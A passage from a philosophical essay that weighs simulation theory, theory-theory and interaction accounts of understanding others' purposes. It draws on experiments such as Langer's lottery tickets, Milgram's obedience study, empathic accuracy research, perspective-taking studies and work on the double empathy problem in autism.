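Critics say that the interaction account describes easy cases but doesn't explain hard ones. Gallagher partly agrees. He says we may begin to theorise or simulate if the cashier starts dancing on the counter, but he thinks such cases are rare. Zahavi answers that he never meant direct perception to explain everything, and he challenges his opponents to show that people need theory or simulation even to notice that someone is frightened. He is also interested in the prior question of how we know that other people have minds at all. The neighbour takes it for granted that the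 woman has a mind, since he would hardly wonder about her purpose if he doubted it.

These replies are fair, but they leave the other accounts to explain the cases in which people struggle to work out someone's purpose. Such cases may be rare among friends and colleagues, but they are more common for doctors, detectives and people who have moved to a new country.

Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, doubts that the account can explain even easy cases on its own. In her example, Jill, red in the face and wearing running clothes, is filling a glass at the tap. An observer could infer that she is thirsty, or could expect her to drink just because people who fill glasses in such circumstances usually do. Borg calls the second method "smart behaviour-reading" and thinks that several interaction accounts amount to it. She argues that in humans it works only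 against a background of attributing mental states.

A month of watching taught the neighbour to predict the pouring but not to explain it, which supports her criticism. But the criticism applies better to Hutto, who thinks that our basic dealings with the world don't involve mental representation, than to Zahavi, who would say that we see Jill's thirst in the way she goes to the tap.

### Agents who share no practices with us

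If McGeer is right, we should understand people less well the more the norms they have learned differ from ours. Looking someone in the eye may express honesty in one culture and disrespect in another, so a visitor can misread it. McGeer points out that non-autistic people have as much trouble understanding autistic people as autistic people have understanding them. This is hard for theory-theory to explain, because an observer with a good general theory of minds should be able to apply it to anyone. But simulation theory predicts the same result, because it depends on the observer being like the person observed.

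On this account, we can still understand some agents that share no practices with us. A squirrel has learned none of our norms, yet we know why it runs up a tree when a dog barks. McGeer borrows Dennett's explanation that any creature with flexible behaviour must pursue its needs fairly sensibly to survive. We therefore have to fall back on assuming that such agents are rational. This works for squirrels because we know roughly what they need. If we didn't know an agent's needs, we could infer much less from this assumption, and we couldn't count on the agent to explain itself in terms we would recognise or to change its behaviour when we found it puzzling.

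We might not notice how little we understand an agent, because we can have a strong impression of seeing a purpose, and agree about what it is, when there is none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle. McGeer notes that viewers readily describe what the shapes think, feel and want, and that their descriptions agree surprisingly well, even though the shapes want nothing.

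## What people's mistakes show about the method they use

People who see plans and feelings in moving triangles are making a mistake, and they tend to make the same one. Psychologists have used shared mistakes to find out how people reach their conclusions. Saxe (2005) illustrates this in *Against simulation* with a rubber ring that slides down a spiral waterslide and shoots off the end above the pool. Many people think the ring will keep curving through the air, but it flies straight on. If they had tested this by sending a toy ring down a model slide, their errors would have fallen evenly on both sides of the right answer. But almost everyone who gets it wrong predicts a curve in the same direction, which suggests that they are applying a false theory of motion.

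### The argument from error

Correct predictions are weak evidence of whether people simulate others or apply a theory, because a good simulation and a good theory give the same answer. Errors can be better evidence. Suppose people have a quirk in how they make decisions that hardly anyone has heard of. A woman who predicts others by running her own decision-making has the quirk too, so it should affect her prediction even if she doesn't know about it. If she instead uses a theory that leaves the quirk out, she will get the answer wrong.

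Stich and Nichols were the first to use this reasoning against simulation theory, in 1992. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People in a certain situation behave in a surprising way.
2. The predictor would behave in the same way if she were in that situation.
3. She fails to predict the behaviour.
4. She imagined the situation correctly.
5. So she didn't make her prediction by simulating.

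Stich and Nichols call predictions "cognitively penetrable" if they depend on what the predictor knows, or wrongly believes, about how people's minds work. Theory-theory implies that our predictions are cognitively penetrable, while Goldman's version of simulation implies that they aren't. Most of the dispute has been about the fourth premise.

### Lottery tickets

Stich and Nichols took their example from the psychologist Ellen Langer. In a study reported in 1975, she sold one-dollar tickets for a football pool at an insurance agency a few days before the Super Bowl. Some buyers chose their ticket, and others took the one she offered. The day before the game, she asked how much they would want to sell it back. Buyers who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, while the others wanted $1.96.

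Stich and Nichols read a description of Langer's study to a group of undergraduates, who predicted no significant difference between the two prices. Harris and Goldman objected that the students had probably imagined the wrong situation. Langer's buyers each knew about only one way of getting a ticket and had days to grow attached to theirs, whereas the students heard about both ways and made their prediction a minute or two later.

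Stich and Nichols accepted this criticism and, with colleagues, designed a better test, which they reported in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*. They first checked whether the effect needed a delay. They gave 30 people a ticket each for a $30 lottery, letting half of them choose theirs from three. After five minutes of judging whether sentences were grammatical, each person named a price for selling the ticket back. The experimenters then filmed an accomplice going through the same procedure twice, once choosing his ticket and once not. They showed each film to a different group of just under 40 observers, who predicted his price and his answers about grammar.

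| Average price | Ticket chosen | Ticket assigned |
|---|---|---|
| What ticket-holders asked | $6.29 | $1.60 |
| What observers predicted | $7.82 | $9.37 |
| What observers predicted, leaving out guesses above $15 | $4.62 | $3.47 |

Neither difference between the observers' predictions was statistically significant. However, they were right 84% of the time on the grammar questions. Stich and Nichols accept that people predict others' judgements of grammar by consulting their own, so the observers may have simulated the man's judgements of grammar but not the other part of his behaviour.

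When the experimenters left out the most extreme guesses, the observers did expect a higher price for the chosen ticket, by $1.15. The guesses were so scattered that it is hard to tell whether the observers missed the effect or just underestimated it.

Kühberger, Perner and colleagues (1995), in *Choice or No Choice*, tried to reproduce the difference between chosen and assigned tickets in four experiments and never succeeded. They concluded that the difference depends on an unknown combination of factors, which makes it a poor standard for judging simulation. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that their own ticket-holders had shown the difference, and that whatever caused it was visible to the observers on film. We often rely on subtle cues in everyday life, such as when judging whether a driver will let us merge, so simulation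 shouldn't need better conditions than the film provided.

This is a good reply if the difference between the two groups of 15 ticket-holders was real. But four attempts to reproduce the effect have failed, so it is a serious possibility that the difference arose by chance. In that case, there was nothing for the observers to predict, and we can't learn anything about their method from their failure.

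### Owners and buyers

The endowment effect, which is much easier to produce, is people's tendency to want more money for something once they own it. In an experiment that Nichols and colleagues cite against simulation, Loewenstein and Adler showed students a mug with their university's logo. They asked roughly half the students to imagine owning the mug and say how much money they would trade it for. Then they gave everyone a mug and offered real trades. In one group, the students who had made predictions expected to want $3.73 on average but actually wanted $5.40. Those who hadn't made a prediction wanted $6.46.

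The students were predicting their own behaviour, so the error can't be due to a difference between two people's minds. Nichols and colleagues add that if we can't even imagine owning a mug that is in front of us, it is a mystery how simulation could ever work. Theory-theorists can simply say that our theory leaves out the endowment effect.

But imagining that we own something may not make us reluctant to give it up. A student without a mug may imagine owning one correctly and still judge an owner's price by how she feels about the mug now. A 2000 study by Leaf Van Boven, David Dunning and George Loewenstein supports this explanation. Owners overestimated what buyers would pay, and buyers underestimated what owners would ask, so each group's predictions were too close to its own price. If owners and buyers had all used the same theory and nothing else, they should have made the same predictions.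 A theory-theorist could reply that people use their own price as evidence of what the mug is worth to anyone. That is possible, but the predictor's own reactions would then play much of the role that simulationists give them.

### Mistaking others for oneself

When owners and buyers misjudge each other in this way, they make the egocentric errors that simulation theory predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites how common these errors are as evidence for the theory.

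Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, describe a well-known 1977 study in which Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "REPENT". Those who agreed thought 60% of other students would also agree, while those who refused thought 27% would. Short and Riggs argue that this hardly needs explaining under simulation theory, because a simulator starts from her own state. A theory-theorist could add a principle that other people mostly think as we do, but Short and Riggs doubt that this would be simple in practice, since many of our beliefs would contradict what we already know about the other person.

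The students' estimates may have been reasonable, since someone who knows nothing else about her fellow students learns a little about them from her own choice. The better evidence for simulation is that people become more egocentric when they have less chance to correct themselves. In 2004 Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed that we start from our own perspective and adjust it step by step until we reach an answer that seems plausible, which often means stopping too soon. In their experiments, people made more egocentric errors when they were in a hurry and fewer when they were paid for accuracy.

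This is close to Gordon's description of projecting our own view onto someone and then correcting it. But we need to know something about the other person to make the corrections. Saxe uses the same work to support a mixed account, in which the simulator uses a theory of mind to decide what to adjust.

We also tend to assume that other people know what we know, a bias called the curse of knowledge. Saxe accepts that simulation easily explains it as a failure to remove one's own knowledge from the inputs. The child who points to Anne's box makes this error in an extreme form. In 2007 Susan Birch and Paul Bloom tested adults with a similar story, in which a girl's sister moves her violin to another box and rearranges the boxes while the girl is out. Adults who knew which box held the violin thought the girl more likely to look there than adults who didn't know, but only if that box now stood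 where the original one had been. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the experiment several times with many more people, and reported in 2014 that the effect was considerably smaller than in the original study. The results from adults on this task therefore give simulation theory only modest support.

The age at which egocentric errors disappear is harder for simulationists to explain. According to Saxe, two-year-olds can already reason correctly about desires that differ from their own, but they take at least another year to do the same for beliefs. Because they have had both beliefs and desires all along, Saxe concludes that they must acquire the concept of belief later. A simulationist could say that it is harder to set aside a belief than a desire, but would need independent evidence.

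### Errors that don't resemble the predictor

People sometimes err by treating another person as more different from themselves than that person is. Saxe's main example is an experiment by Ted Ruffman with four-year-olds. A child and an adult sit in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. They both see the experimenter move a bead from the round dish into a bag, but only the child knows that it is green. The experimenter then asks the child what colour the adult thinks the bead is.

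The child knows that the bead is green, but the adult can't know whether it is red or green. A child who simulated her properly would say that she doesn't know, and a child who failed to set aside his own knowledge would say "green". Most of the children said "red", and none said "yellow". Saxe thinks they were applying a false rule, that someone who doesn't know something must be wrong about it. Short and Riggs believe that simulation can explain the result if we take into account young children's limited capacity to process information. But a limited capacity alone would more naturally lead a child to say "green", so their explanation also has to show why most children said "red".

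Adults make similar errors. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. People took about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but they expected their spouse to take more credit and less blame. Students who didn't know the couples expected this even more strongly.

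This seems better evidence against simulation than the lottery ticket findings. A wife who used her own mind as a model would have expected her husband to be as even-handed as she was, and she would have been right. Instead, her prediction matched the popular belief that people flatter themselves. Her mistake is hard to explain as a failure to imagine his situation, since she had just answered the same questions about the same marriage.

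Simulationists can still say that the inputs were wrong, perhaps because she imagined her husband as vainer than he is. Saxe replies that they then have to explain why people get the inputs wrong in this particular way. If people do so because they believe others are vain, a theory about people produces the error, even if a simulation follows.

### Forecasts of obedience

In 1963 Stanley Milgram reported an experiment in which people thought they were helping to test how well a student learned pairs of words. The experimenter told them to give the student increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes. The student was an accomplice who received no shocks but showed growing signs of distress. Of the 40 participants, 26 continued to the strongest shock.

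Milgram also described the procedure in detail to fourteen final-year psychology students at Yale and asked how many people out of a hundred would go that far. The highest estimate was three. Some of the students would almost certainly have obeyed if they had been participants, so the argument from error seems to apply. Theory-theorists can say that the students believed ordinary people don't torture strangers, and knew too little about the effect of authority.

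Short and Riggs explain the same forecasts by the difference between how the students and the participants felt. The students were calm, had time to think, and had no experimenter in a white coat giving them orders. Fourteen of the participants showed signs of nervous laughter and three had uncontrollable seizures. Short and Riggs argue that the students' simulations left out the tendency to conform because nothing in their own situation triggered it. They suggest that simulations can also fail in this way when the predictor reasons slowly and carefully about someone who is reacting quickly.

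Günter Bierbrauer tested whether people predict obedience better when they see it. According to Stich and Nichols, observers who watched an exact re-enactment of one participant obeying to the end still greatly underestimated how many others would obey, and so did people who had played the participant's part themselves. This makes it less likely that the Yale students went wrong because they had only a description. But people acting a part know that nobody is getting hurt and that they can stop, so they may not have felt the pressure that made Milgram's participants obey.

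Stich and Nichols complain that a determined simulationist can always find some difference between the imagined situation and the real one. The two never match exactly, so if any mismatch excuses an error, no experiment could refute simulation theory. It would also be hard to explain why our predictions are usually right. Short and Riggs improve on a general appeal to wrong inputs by specifying which differences matter. Their explanation implies, for example, that students should predict more obedience if the experimenter first makes them tense and puts them under pressure from an authority.

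Their explanation fits less well with an experiment on beliefs that persist after the evidence for them is discredited. Ross and colleagues told people that a test had shown them to be unusually good or bad at a task, and about an hour later explained that the result was bogus. Many went on believing it. When Stich and Nichols described this experiment to their students, more of them predicted the outcome wrongly than correctly. Harris suggested that the students had heard about the test result and the correction together, and so never had time to believe the result. Stich and Nichols then tried separating the two with a handful of students, and most still predicted wrongly. The trial was informal, but calmness seems a less likely explanation here than in Milgram's case.

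Short and Riggs's defence also makes simulation harder to distinguish from the rationality account. If simulators leave out other people's biases, they will predict roughly what a calm and sensible person would do. Someone who just assumed that people are rational would make the same mistake about obedience. In the marriage study, by contrast, people expected too much bias.

Heal's version of simulation avoids most of these objections because she never applied it to things people do for no good reason. For example, people ask for more money when selling a lottery ticket they chose themselves, and she wouldn't expect us to discover this by thinking about lottery tickets.

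Nichols and Stich later moved closer to the simulation view. As Saxe reports, they observed in 2003 that we predict some mental processes well, such as the conclusions people draw from evidence, and others badly, such as biased decisions. They took accuracy as a sign of simulation and inaccuracy as a sign of another method. Saxe disagrees, because the rough theories people keep are the ones that usually work. She is right that an accurate prediction doesn't show how someone made it.

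### What brain scans can decide

Different parts of the brain are active when people think about beliefs and when they watch actions. Saxe describes studies in which people read stories in a scanner. Three regions, the left and right temporo-parietal junctions and the posterior cingulate, responded to stories about true and false beliefs. They didn't respond in the same way to stories about physical causes, someone's appearance, or bodily sensations such as hunger. They also didn't respond to stories about out-of-date photographs, which misrepresent the world much as false beliefs do. The human mirror system, which is active when people watch actions, is in the inferior parietal cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus.

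This is good evidence that we don't attribute beliefs just by mirroring what we see. But Goldman, in *Mirroring, Mindreading, and Simulation*, agrees that mirroring isn't itself mindreading, and that much simulation doesn't involve mirroring. The scans don't show whether the regions Saxe describes store a theory or help people imagine another point of view.

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem noticed that people explaining their own actions often made the same errors as observers who had only read about those actions. He concluded that everyone uses a theory of behaviour to explain both their own actions and other people's. If he is right, the same brain regions could be active in both cases without any simulation, so scans showing this overlap wouldn't settle whether people understand others by simulating them.

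Saxe proposes a more specific test for mirror neurons. An experimenter looks at an apple on a table, and then a screen blocks his view. The monkey, but not the experimenter, sees someone remove the apple. The experimenter then reaches for the apple he believes is there. Earlier recordings had shown that these neurons respond differently to reaching for a hidden object and miming the same reach with no object. If they also fired when the experimenter reached for the missing apple, they would be responding to more than the presence of a target. If they didn't, they would be a poor candidate for detecting the reason for an action. Neither result would show how people make deliberate predictions.

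### What would settle the dispute

In a decisive experiment, the experimenters would need to reliably produce a quirk, measure it in the predictors themselves, and know what the predictors believe about it. The endowment effect would be a reasonable choice if some people who show it strongly also believe that owning a mug makes no difference to its price.

| How such people predict an owner's price | What this would suggest |
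|---|---|
| They expect the owner to ask more, as they would themselves | They simulate, since their theory would give a different answer |
| They expect ownership to make no difference | They use their theory, since a simulation would include the effect |
| They start near their own price and move it towards what they believe | They use both |

Simulationists could still blame an unexpected result on wrong inputs. Theory-theorists could explain it away just as easily, because they think much of our theory is tacit. If people correctly predicted an effect they said they didn't believe in, a theory-theorist could claim they had known about it unconsciously. To make the test fair, simulationists would have to say beforehand which features of the situation a predictor needs to match, and theory-theorists would have to say what the tacit theory contains.

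On the present evidence, people probably use both simulation and a theory of how minds work. Simulation best explains why people are more egocentric when hurried, and theory best explains why spouses expect each other to be vain. Saxe points out that simulationists who accept this mixture give up their view's main attraction, the idea that we could understand other people without knowing anything about minds.

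Nearly all of these experiments, however, test forward prediction. The experimenters describe a situation or show it on film and ask what someone will do or think. The neighbour who watches the woman pour water on a stone must instead infer her purpose from what she does, and he could make either kind of mistake. He might assume that she is testing a sealant because that is the only reason he would do it, or that she is devout because he thinks old women with strange habits usually are. To find out which mistake people tend to make, an experimenter could secretly give an actor a purpose, ask observers to guess it, and compare their wrong guesses with what they would have been doing in the actor's place and with what they believe about people like the actor.

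## How much likeness and information an accurate reading needs

One person may misread another because she is too unlike him to see things his way, or because she doesn't know enough about him. Simulation theory makes likeness essential, while theory-theory implies that enough information can make up for a difference. To compare the two theories, psychologists need to measure how accurately people read others, as well as what kinds of mistakes they make.

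### Measuring empathic accuracy

The psychologist William Ickes, who introduced the term "empathic accuracy" with William Tooke in 1988, developed the usual way to measure it. Two people talk while a camera records them. One of them then watches the recording, stops it wherever she remembers having a particular thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. The experimenter plays the recording to someone else, pausing it at the same points, and asks him to write down what she was thinking or feeling. Judges then score how closely his guesses match her notes.

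According to Ickes's summary, strangers get about 20% of the available points on average, while close friends and married couples get up to about 35%. Hardly anyone scores above 60%. These figures understate how well people read minds in daily life, because the task is to guess the content of a passing thought. A woman may know why her husband prefers the far café and still fail to guess that, halfway through a conversation about it, he was thinking about his knee. The method also treats the speaker's own notes as the truth, although the speaker may have forgotten a thought or tidied it up.

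Friends read each other more accurately than strangers do, but they are usually also more alike and know more about each other, so the accuracy scores don't show which of these makes the difference.

### Imagining and asking

Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), ran 25 experiments and found no consistent sign that people did better on mindreading tests when told to put themselves in the other person's shoes. This suggests that people need more than extra effort to see the other person's side. Before the experiments, the researchers had described a set of mindreading tests to 336 people, and about two thirds predicted that taking the other person's perspective would help.

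In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers from photographs or short films. They had to name the emotion in a face or posture, choose the word that best fitted a pair of eyes, or tell real smiles from fake ones and lies from the truth. Some were told to adopt the stranger's perspective "as if you were that person", while a control group got no special instructions. The first group took longer and said they had tried harder to see things from the stranger's side, but on the whole they did slightly worse. In the first experiment, they named 17.9 of 24 emotions correctly, compared with 19.1 for the control group. Neither group detected lies better than chance. Copying the smile they were watching didn't help people either, which offers no support to Lipps's idea that we recognise feelings by imitating them, though he meant instinctive imitation.

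Imagining may fail with strangers because people have so little information about them. Yet the imaginers were again slightly less accurate in the next nine experiments, where most participants predicted the tastes or opinions of their own partner or of somebody they had just met. Across all 25 experiments, the imaginers were less accurate by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the difference varied too much between experiments to show that imagining reduces accuracy.

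In the story of the girl whose sister moves her violin, people who imagined being the girl did make smaller egocentric errors. But relying less on one's own opinions doesn't reveal what another person thinks. In one of the experiments with couples, the control group's predictions of their partners' opinions correlated at 0.57 with their own opinions, while the imaginers' predictions correlated at only 0.37. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate.

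In the last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. They recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One member of each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with 20 statements. Beforehand, some predictors spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if living it themselves. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all the statements, or about half of them.

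| What the predictor did | Correlation between predicted and actual opinions | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 0.65 and 0.66 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

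People who had asked about everything did better on the test because they had heard the answers, but they were hardly more confident than those who had imagined. On a scale from 0 to 10, the askers rated their confidence at 7.6 and the imaginers at 7.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Imagining had no reliable effect on confidence in the other experiments either. If people can't tell which method has made them more accurate, they have little reason to choose the better one.

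Those who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The statements were unrelated by design, so an answer about one did not help with the others. An answer about someone's purpose may help explain other things too. If the woman with the jug says that she pours the water for her dead mother, her neighbour can also make sense of the flowers, the early hour and the woman's annoyance when someone parks by the stone.

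These results are compatible with simulation theory, because the control group were also trying to work out what someone else thought and may have been simulating without being told to. The experiments show that a deliberate effort to imagine adds nothing to what people already do. They also dealt mainly with feelings, tastes and opinions, and the partners had no obvious reason to lie. A man who is avoiding a former colleague may well hide this by saying that he likes the coffee. Even so, *Through a looking glass darkly* concludes that the most widely effective way to become more accurate is probably to avoid inference altogether, and that imagining or paying closer attention to behaviour helps only in very specific circumstances.

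### When likeness is enough

Simulation can be accurate when the observer is in the same situation as the other person. Eyal and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people guessed how a man had felt about a series of emotive pictures. Some watched a film of his face as he looked at the pictures, and others saw the pictures themselves. Those who saw the pictures were far more accurate. People also greatly overestimated how well they could read his face. Simulation theory would predict the difference in accuracy, because most people react to such pictures in similar ways, so the viewers' own reactions were a good guide to his.

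Being in a similar situation can also mislead. Someone who puts on a blindfold to learn what blindness is like experiences what it is like to have just lost her sight, which is a poor guide to the life of someone who has never been able to see.

Spaulding, in *Cognitive Empathy*, discusses Edward Snowden, who in 2013 gave journalists thousands of classified documents about American government surveillance. He said he wanted citizens to know how far their government was monitoring them, while many people in that government called him a traitor. To work out his reasons by simulation, someone must care about privacy and rank it above safety as he does, and weigh the risk of a treason charge against the benefit of publicity much as he did. Otherwise she will find out only what she would have done. Spaulding thinks that in such cases it is better to reason from what we know about the man, the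 law and people who take risks for a cause. This works whether or not we resemble him, but it takes more effort, so we may reasonably prefer simulation for people like ourselves when little depends on the answer.

Likeness can also make people accurate without giving them insight. In a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch, husbands and wives would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed complete agreement. A wife who did so would score well because couples tend to agree, even if she had no idea why her husband had those preferences. To show that she understood him, she would have to be right about the questions on which they differed.

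### The double empathy problem

Psychologists have long attributed the difficulties between autistic and non-autistic people to a deficit in the autistic person. Autistic children's failures on the Sally-Anne task seemed to support this. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that the difficulty runs both ways, as McGeer later did, and called this the double empathy problem. He traced it to differences in experience and expectations. Dinishak (2023), in *Empathy, Like-mindedness, and Autism*, found an earlier statement of the idea in a footnote to a 2004 book co-written by Baron-Cohen, which says of autistic and non-autistic people that "each is mindblind to the other".

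In a 2016 study, Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move a pair of triangles to act out interactions, such as one triangle mocking the other. Non-autistic viewers were better at identifying the intended interaction when a non-autistic person had moved the triangles. Autistic viewers did no better with films made by autistic people than with those made by non-autistic people.

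Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues filmed autistic and non-autistic people's real reactions to one of four events, such as hearing a joke or being kept waiting. Non-autistic viewers then tried to identify the event, and they were right more often about the non-autistic people. In a second study, viewers rated the two groups as equally expressive for three of the four events, so the difference wasn't simply because autistic people show less. Autistic people reacted differently, and the viewers didn't know how to interpret their reactions.

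These studies are good evidence for half of Milton's claim, that non-autistic people have trouble reading autistic people. A theory that attributes the whole difficulty to a deficit in the autistic person's mindreading wouldn't predict this. The studies are weaker evidence that likeness is what matters, because being autistic gave viewers in the first study no advantage. One possible reason is that autistic people differ a great deal from one another, so two people with the same diagnosis may not move or react alike.

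In a study of direct interaction published in 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues arranged 72 adults in nine chains of eight. The first person in each chain heard a story and told it to the second, who told it to the third, and so on. Three chains had only autistic people, three had only non-autistic people, and three alternated between the two. The autistic chains preserved about as much of the story as the non-autistic ones, but the mixed chains lost detail faster. This became one of the most widely cited results in support of the double empathy problem.

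In 2025 Crompton and her colleagues published a much larger version, with just over 300 participants, in which mixed chains passed on as much information as the others. The earlier finding that autistic people communicate well with each other held up, but the loss of information between the groups wasn't reproduced. The first study had only three chains of each kind, so one or two forgetful people could have made a large difference.

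The failure matters less for mindreading than it might seem, because repeating a story takes attention and a good memory but not much insight into what the speaker is trying to do. For the same reason, the original result would also have mattered less if it had been confirmed. In 2024 Lucy Livingston, Luca Hargitai and Punit Shah made the broader criticism that the double empathy problem is poorly defined and that researchers have confused it with several other things. If reading a gesture, remembering a story and liking one's partner all count as empathy, almost any difference between the groups can be taken as support. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that non-autistic people misread autistic people's movements and reactions than for the general one.

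### Reasons an observer may be unable to see

When simulationists discuss people who are hard to understand, they usually mean people with different beliefs or values. A parent trying to understand a teenager can set aside her own respect for the rules and give more weight to what his friends think. Dinishak argues that some differences between autistic and non-autistic people go deeper. Matt, an autistic man, remembers being terrified in a drive-through car wash as a child because the brushes sounded like machine-gun fire, and he couldn't explain at the time why he was upset. Some autistic people can't feel where their limbs are without looking, and others have trouble starting or stopping a movement.

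Such differences can lead an observer to miss a purpose or to see one that isn't there. Some autistic people say hand-flapping helps them feel where their body is, but observers often take it for a meaningless symptom. If an autistic person turns away when called or walks off mid-conversation, others tend to think he wants to avoid them, although he may not have meant to move at all.

The usual remedy is for the observer to set aside whatever she doesn't share with the other person. Dinishak doubts this could work here, because someone who has sensed and moved differently since infancy will have developed differently in almost every respect. The observer can't set aside her own sense of where her arms are the way she might set aside an opinion. Even if she could, it isn't clear that the two would still be alike enough for her to use herself as a model. Dinishak concludes that non-autistic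 people may be unable to use simulation to understand some autistic people as acting for reasons at all.

The other accounts may not help much, because they also depend on likeness. Davidson's interpreter has to assume that she and the speaker share most of their beliefs. Those who think we can simply see what others intend rely on expressions and gestures that both people share. Dinishak leaves open whether some other method would succeed, and stresses that an action may have a meaning even if no observer can find it.

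Her examples suggest a more hopeful answer in many cases. Once Matt has told us what the brushes sounded like, we can easily understand his terror and even imagine it. The observer lacked a fact about how things sounded to him and couldn't have learned it by imagining. A theory-theorist can use such facts to explain hand-flapping, just as she could explain a compulsion she had never felt. The problem is much harder when the other person can't speak or write, since most of what we know about such experiences comes from people who have described them.

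Stich, an opponent of simulation theory, gave another reason why likeness matters in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). He argued that to say someone believes it is raining is to say he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "it is raining" and mean it. The two states must be alike in what they cause, in the other beliefs that surround them, and in what they refer to. Similarity is a matter of degree, so the less a person resembles us in these respects, the less clearly any description in terms of our own beliefs fits him.

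Stich's best-known example is Mrs T., an old woman who was losing her memory. When asked what had happened to President McKinley, she correctly answered that he had been assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. It seems wrong to say that she believed McKinley had been assassinated, but also not quite right to say that she had no such belief. Stich thought the same difficulty would arise for young children, animals and people whose whole view of the world is foreign to us.

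Dinishak has a different worry, that someone may have a good reason we can't see. For Stich, we could know everything about Mrs T.'s brain and there could still be no true answer to whether she believes it. More information would then improve our predictions, but "believes" still wouldn't be the right word. His argument gives both theory-theorists and simulationists a reason to expect trouble reading unfamiliar minds.

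The conclusion is less drastic for someone who wants to know a purpose, because a rough description can be enough. Suppose the woman at the gate says that the water keeps illness out, but has no view on how it does so or whether it would work for the house next door. "She believes that water prevents disease" may then be a poor description of her state of mind. Her neighbour can still correctly say that she pours the water to protect her family. He will go wrong only if he takes the description of her belief too literally and expects her to pour water on the doorsteps of sick friends too.

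### Misreading with a motive

Observers who have plenty of information may still reach opposite conclusions. In July 2014 a police officer in New York put Eric Garner in a chokehold while arresting him on suspicion of selling loose cigarettes, and Garner died. Spaulding's *Do You See What I See?* describes how a radio producer and her friend, a police officer, watched a bystander's video of the whole arrest together. The officer thought Garner was stalling and refusing to obey, even when he was on the ground. The producer thought he was trying to reason with the police, and then telling them truthfully that he couldn't breathe. After talking for four hours, they agreed on almost nothing.

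Spaulding explains such disagreements partly by how similar to ourselves we judge the other person to be. We tend to assume that people who seem similar think and feel as we would, but to fall back on stereotypes for people who seem different, and to attribute simpler motives and cruder emotions to them. The judgement may rest on something superficial, such as age or race, or on whatever is prominent at the time. A reader who wrongly thinks she resembles someone may therefore project her own mind onto him as readily as if she did resemble him.

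The reader's own aims can also distort the result. We often want to protect our self-esteem or our view of the world as well as to be accurate. We blame our own side's failures on circumstances and the other side's on its character. In 1954 Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril reported that students from two rival universities disagreed about which team had played dirty after watching the same film of a football match.

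Disagreement alone doesn't prove that either side has a motive for misreading. The producer had worked in a correctional facility and her friend was a police officer, so each may have noticed things the other had no reason to look for. People also favour evidence for what they already think when they have nothing to gain by it, and Spaulding reports that they do so even when rewarded for accuracy. If accuracy changed with what the reader stood to gain or lose, that would be better evidence of a motive.

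Some evidence suggests that accuracy also depends on motivation. In 1995 Jeffry Simpson, Ickes and Tami Blackstone found that people in dating relationships were worse at inferring their partner's thoughts when the relationship felt insecure and the partner was assessing attractive alternatives. They had every opportunity to read their partners well, but the truth might have hurt. In 2001 Kristi Klein and Sara Hodges reported that women were better than men at inferring a woman's thoughts from a film, but that the difference disappeared when the experimenters paid for accurate answers, so the men had apparently been capable of it all along.

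Spaulding points out that neither simulation theory nor theory-theory predicts these distortions, though both can accommodate them. A simulator can choose convenient beliefs to imagine, and a theorist can choose a convenient explanation. The rationality account describes the pattern fairly well if we suppose that people assume good sense in their friends but not in their opponents, but it doesn't explain why they would. If the neighbour wants the stone moved because it blocks his drive, he will easily believe that the woman waters it to annoy him, and watching her carefully for a month may only make him more certain.

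### Separating likeness from familiarity

Theory-theory best explains why asking works so much better than imagining, since a reader needs facts that imagining can't supply, while simulation theory best explains why people who look at the same pictures as someone else can tell how he felt. The trouble that non-autistic people have in reading autistic people is consistent with both simulation theory and McGeer's appeal to shared norms, and a theory-theorist could reply that most non-autistic people have had little opportunity to learn how autistic people react. Likeness and familiarity go together here, as they do when friends are compared with strangers, and none of these studies separates their effects.

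To separate the effects of likeness and information, an experimenter would have to vary them independently. She could measure how many strangers react to various situations, then pair some readers with a close match and others with someone very different. She would then randomly assign how much each reader learns about the other person. Some would learn nothing, some would read a full account of what he had done and why, and some would spend the same amount of time talking to him. Finally, each reader would watch him do something new and try to identify his purpose, which he would have privately written down beforehand.

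If accuracy depends on likeness, readers who resemble a person should read that person better even when they know nothing about them, and very different readers should remain poor however much they learn. If it depends on information, the gap between similar and different readers should close as they learn more. The interaction account would gain support if talking to the person helped more than getting the same facts in writing. Apperly and colleagues' large study of adolescents and adults suggests that the gap would narrow but not close, since even the best mindreaders did slightly better with people who resembled them.

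The test should include actions for which the reader would have had a different purpose, because otherwise a reader who resembles the agent could succeed just by assuming that everyone is like her. The experimenter would also have to measure likeness before the pairs meet, because getting to know each other may make people more alike. In the experiment with couples, those who had discussed all the statements then gave answers more similar to their partner's than the control group did.

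## Why unreadable behaviour is called crazy

An observer may find that someone's behaviour makes no sense if she has little in common with him and knows little about him. Suppose an acquaintance offers to sell her his car for £500 when it looks worth £10,000. She had assumed that he wants money, knows what cars cost and acts accordingly. The offer doesn't fit these assumptions, so she has to change at least one of them.

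| What she revises | What she might now suppose | What she should then expect |
|---|---|---|
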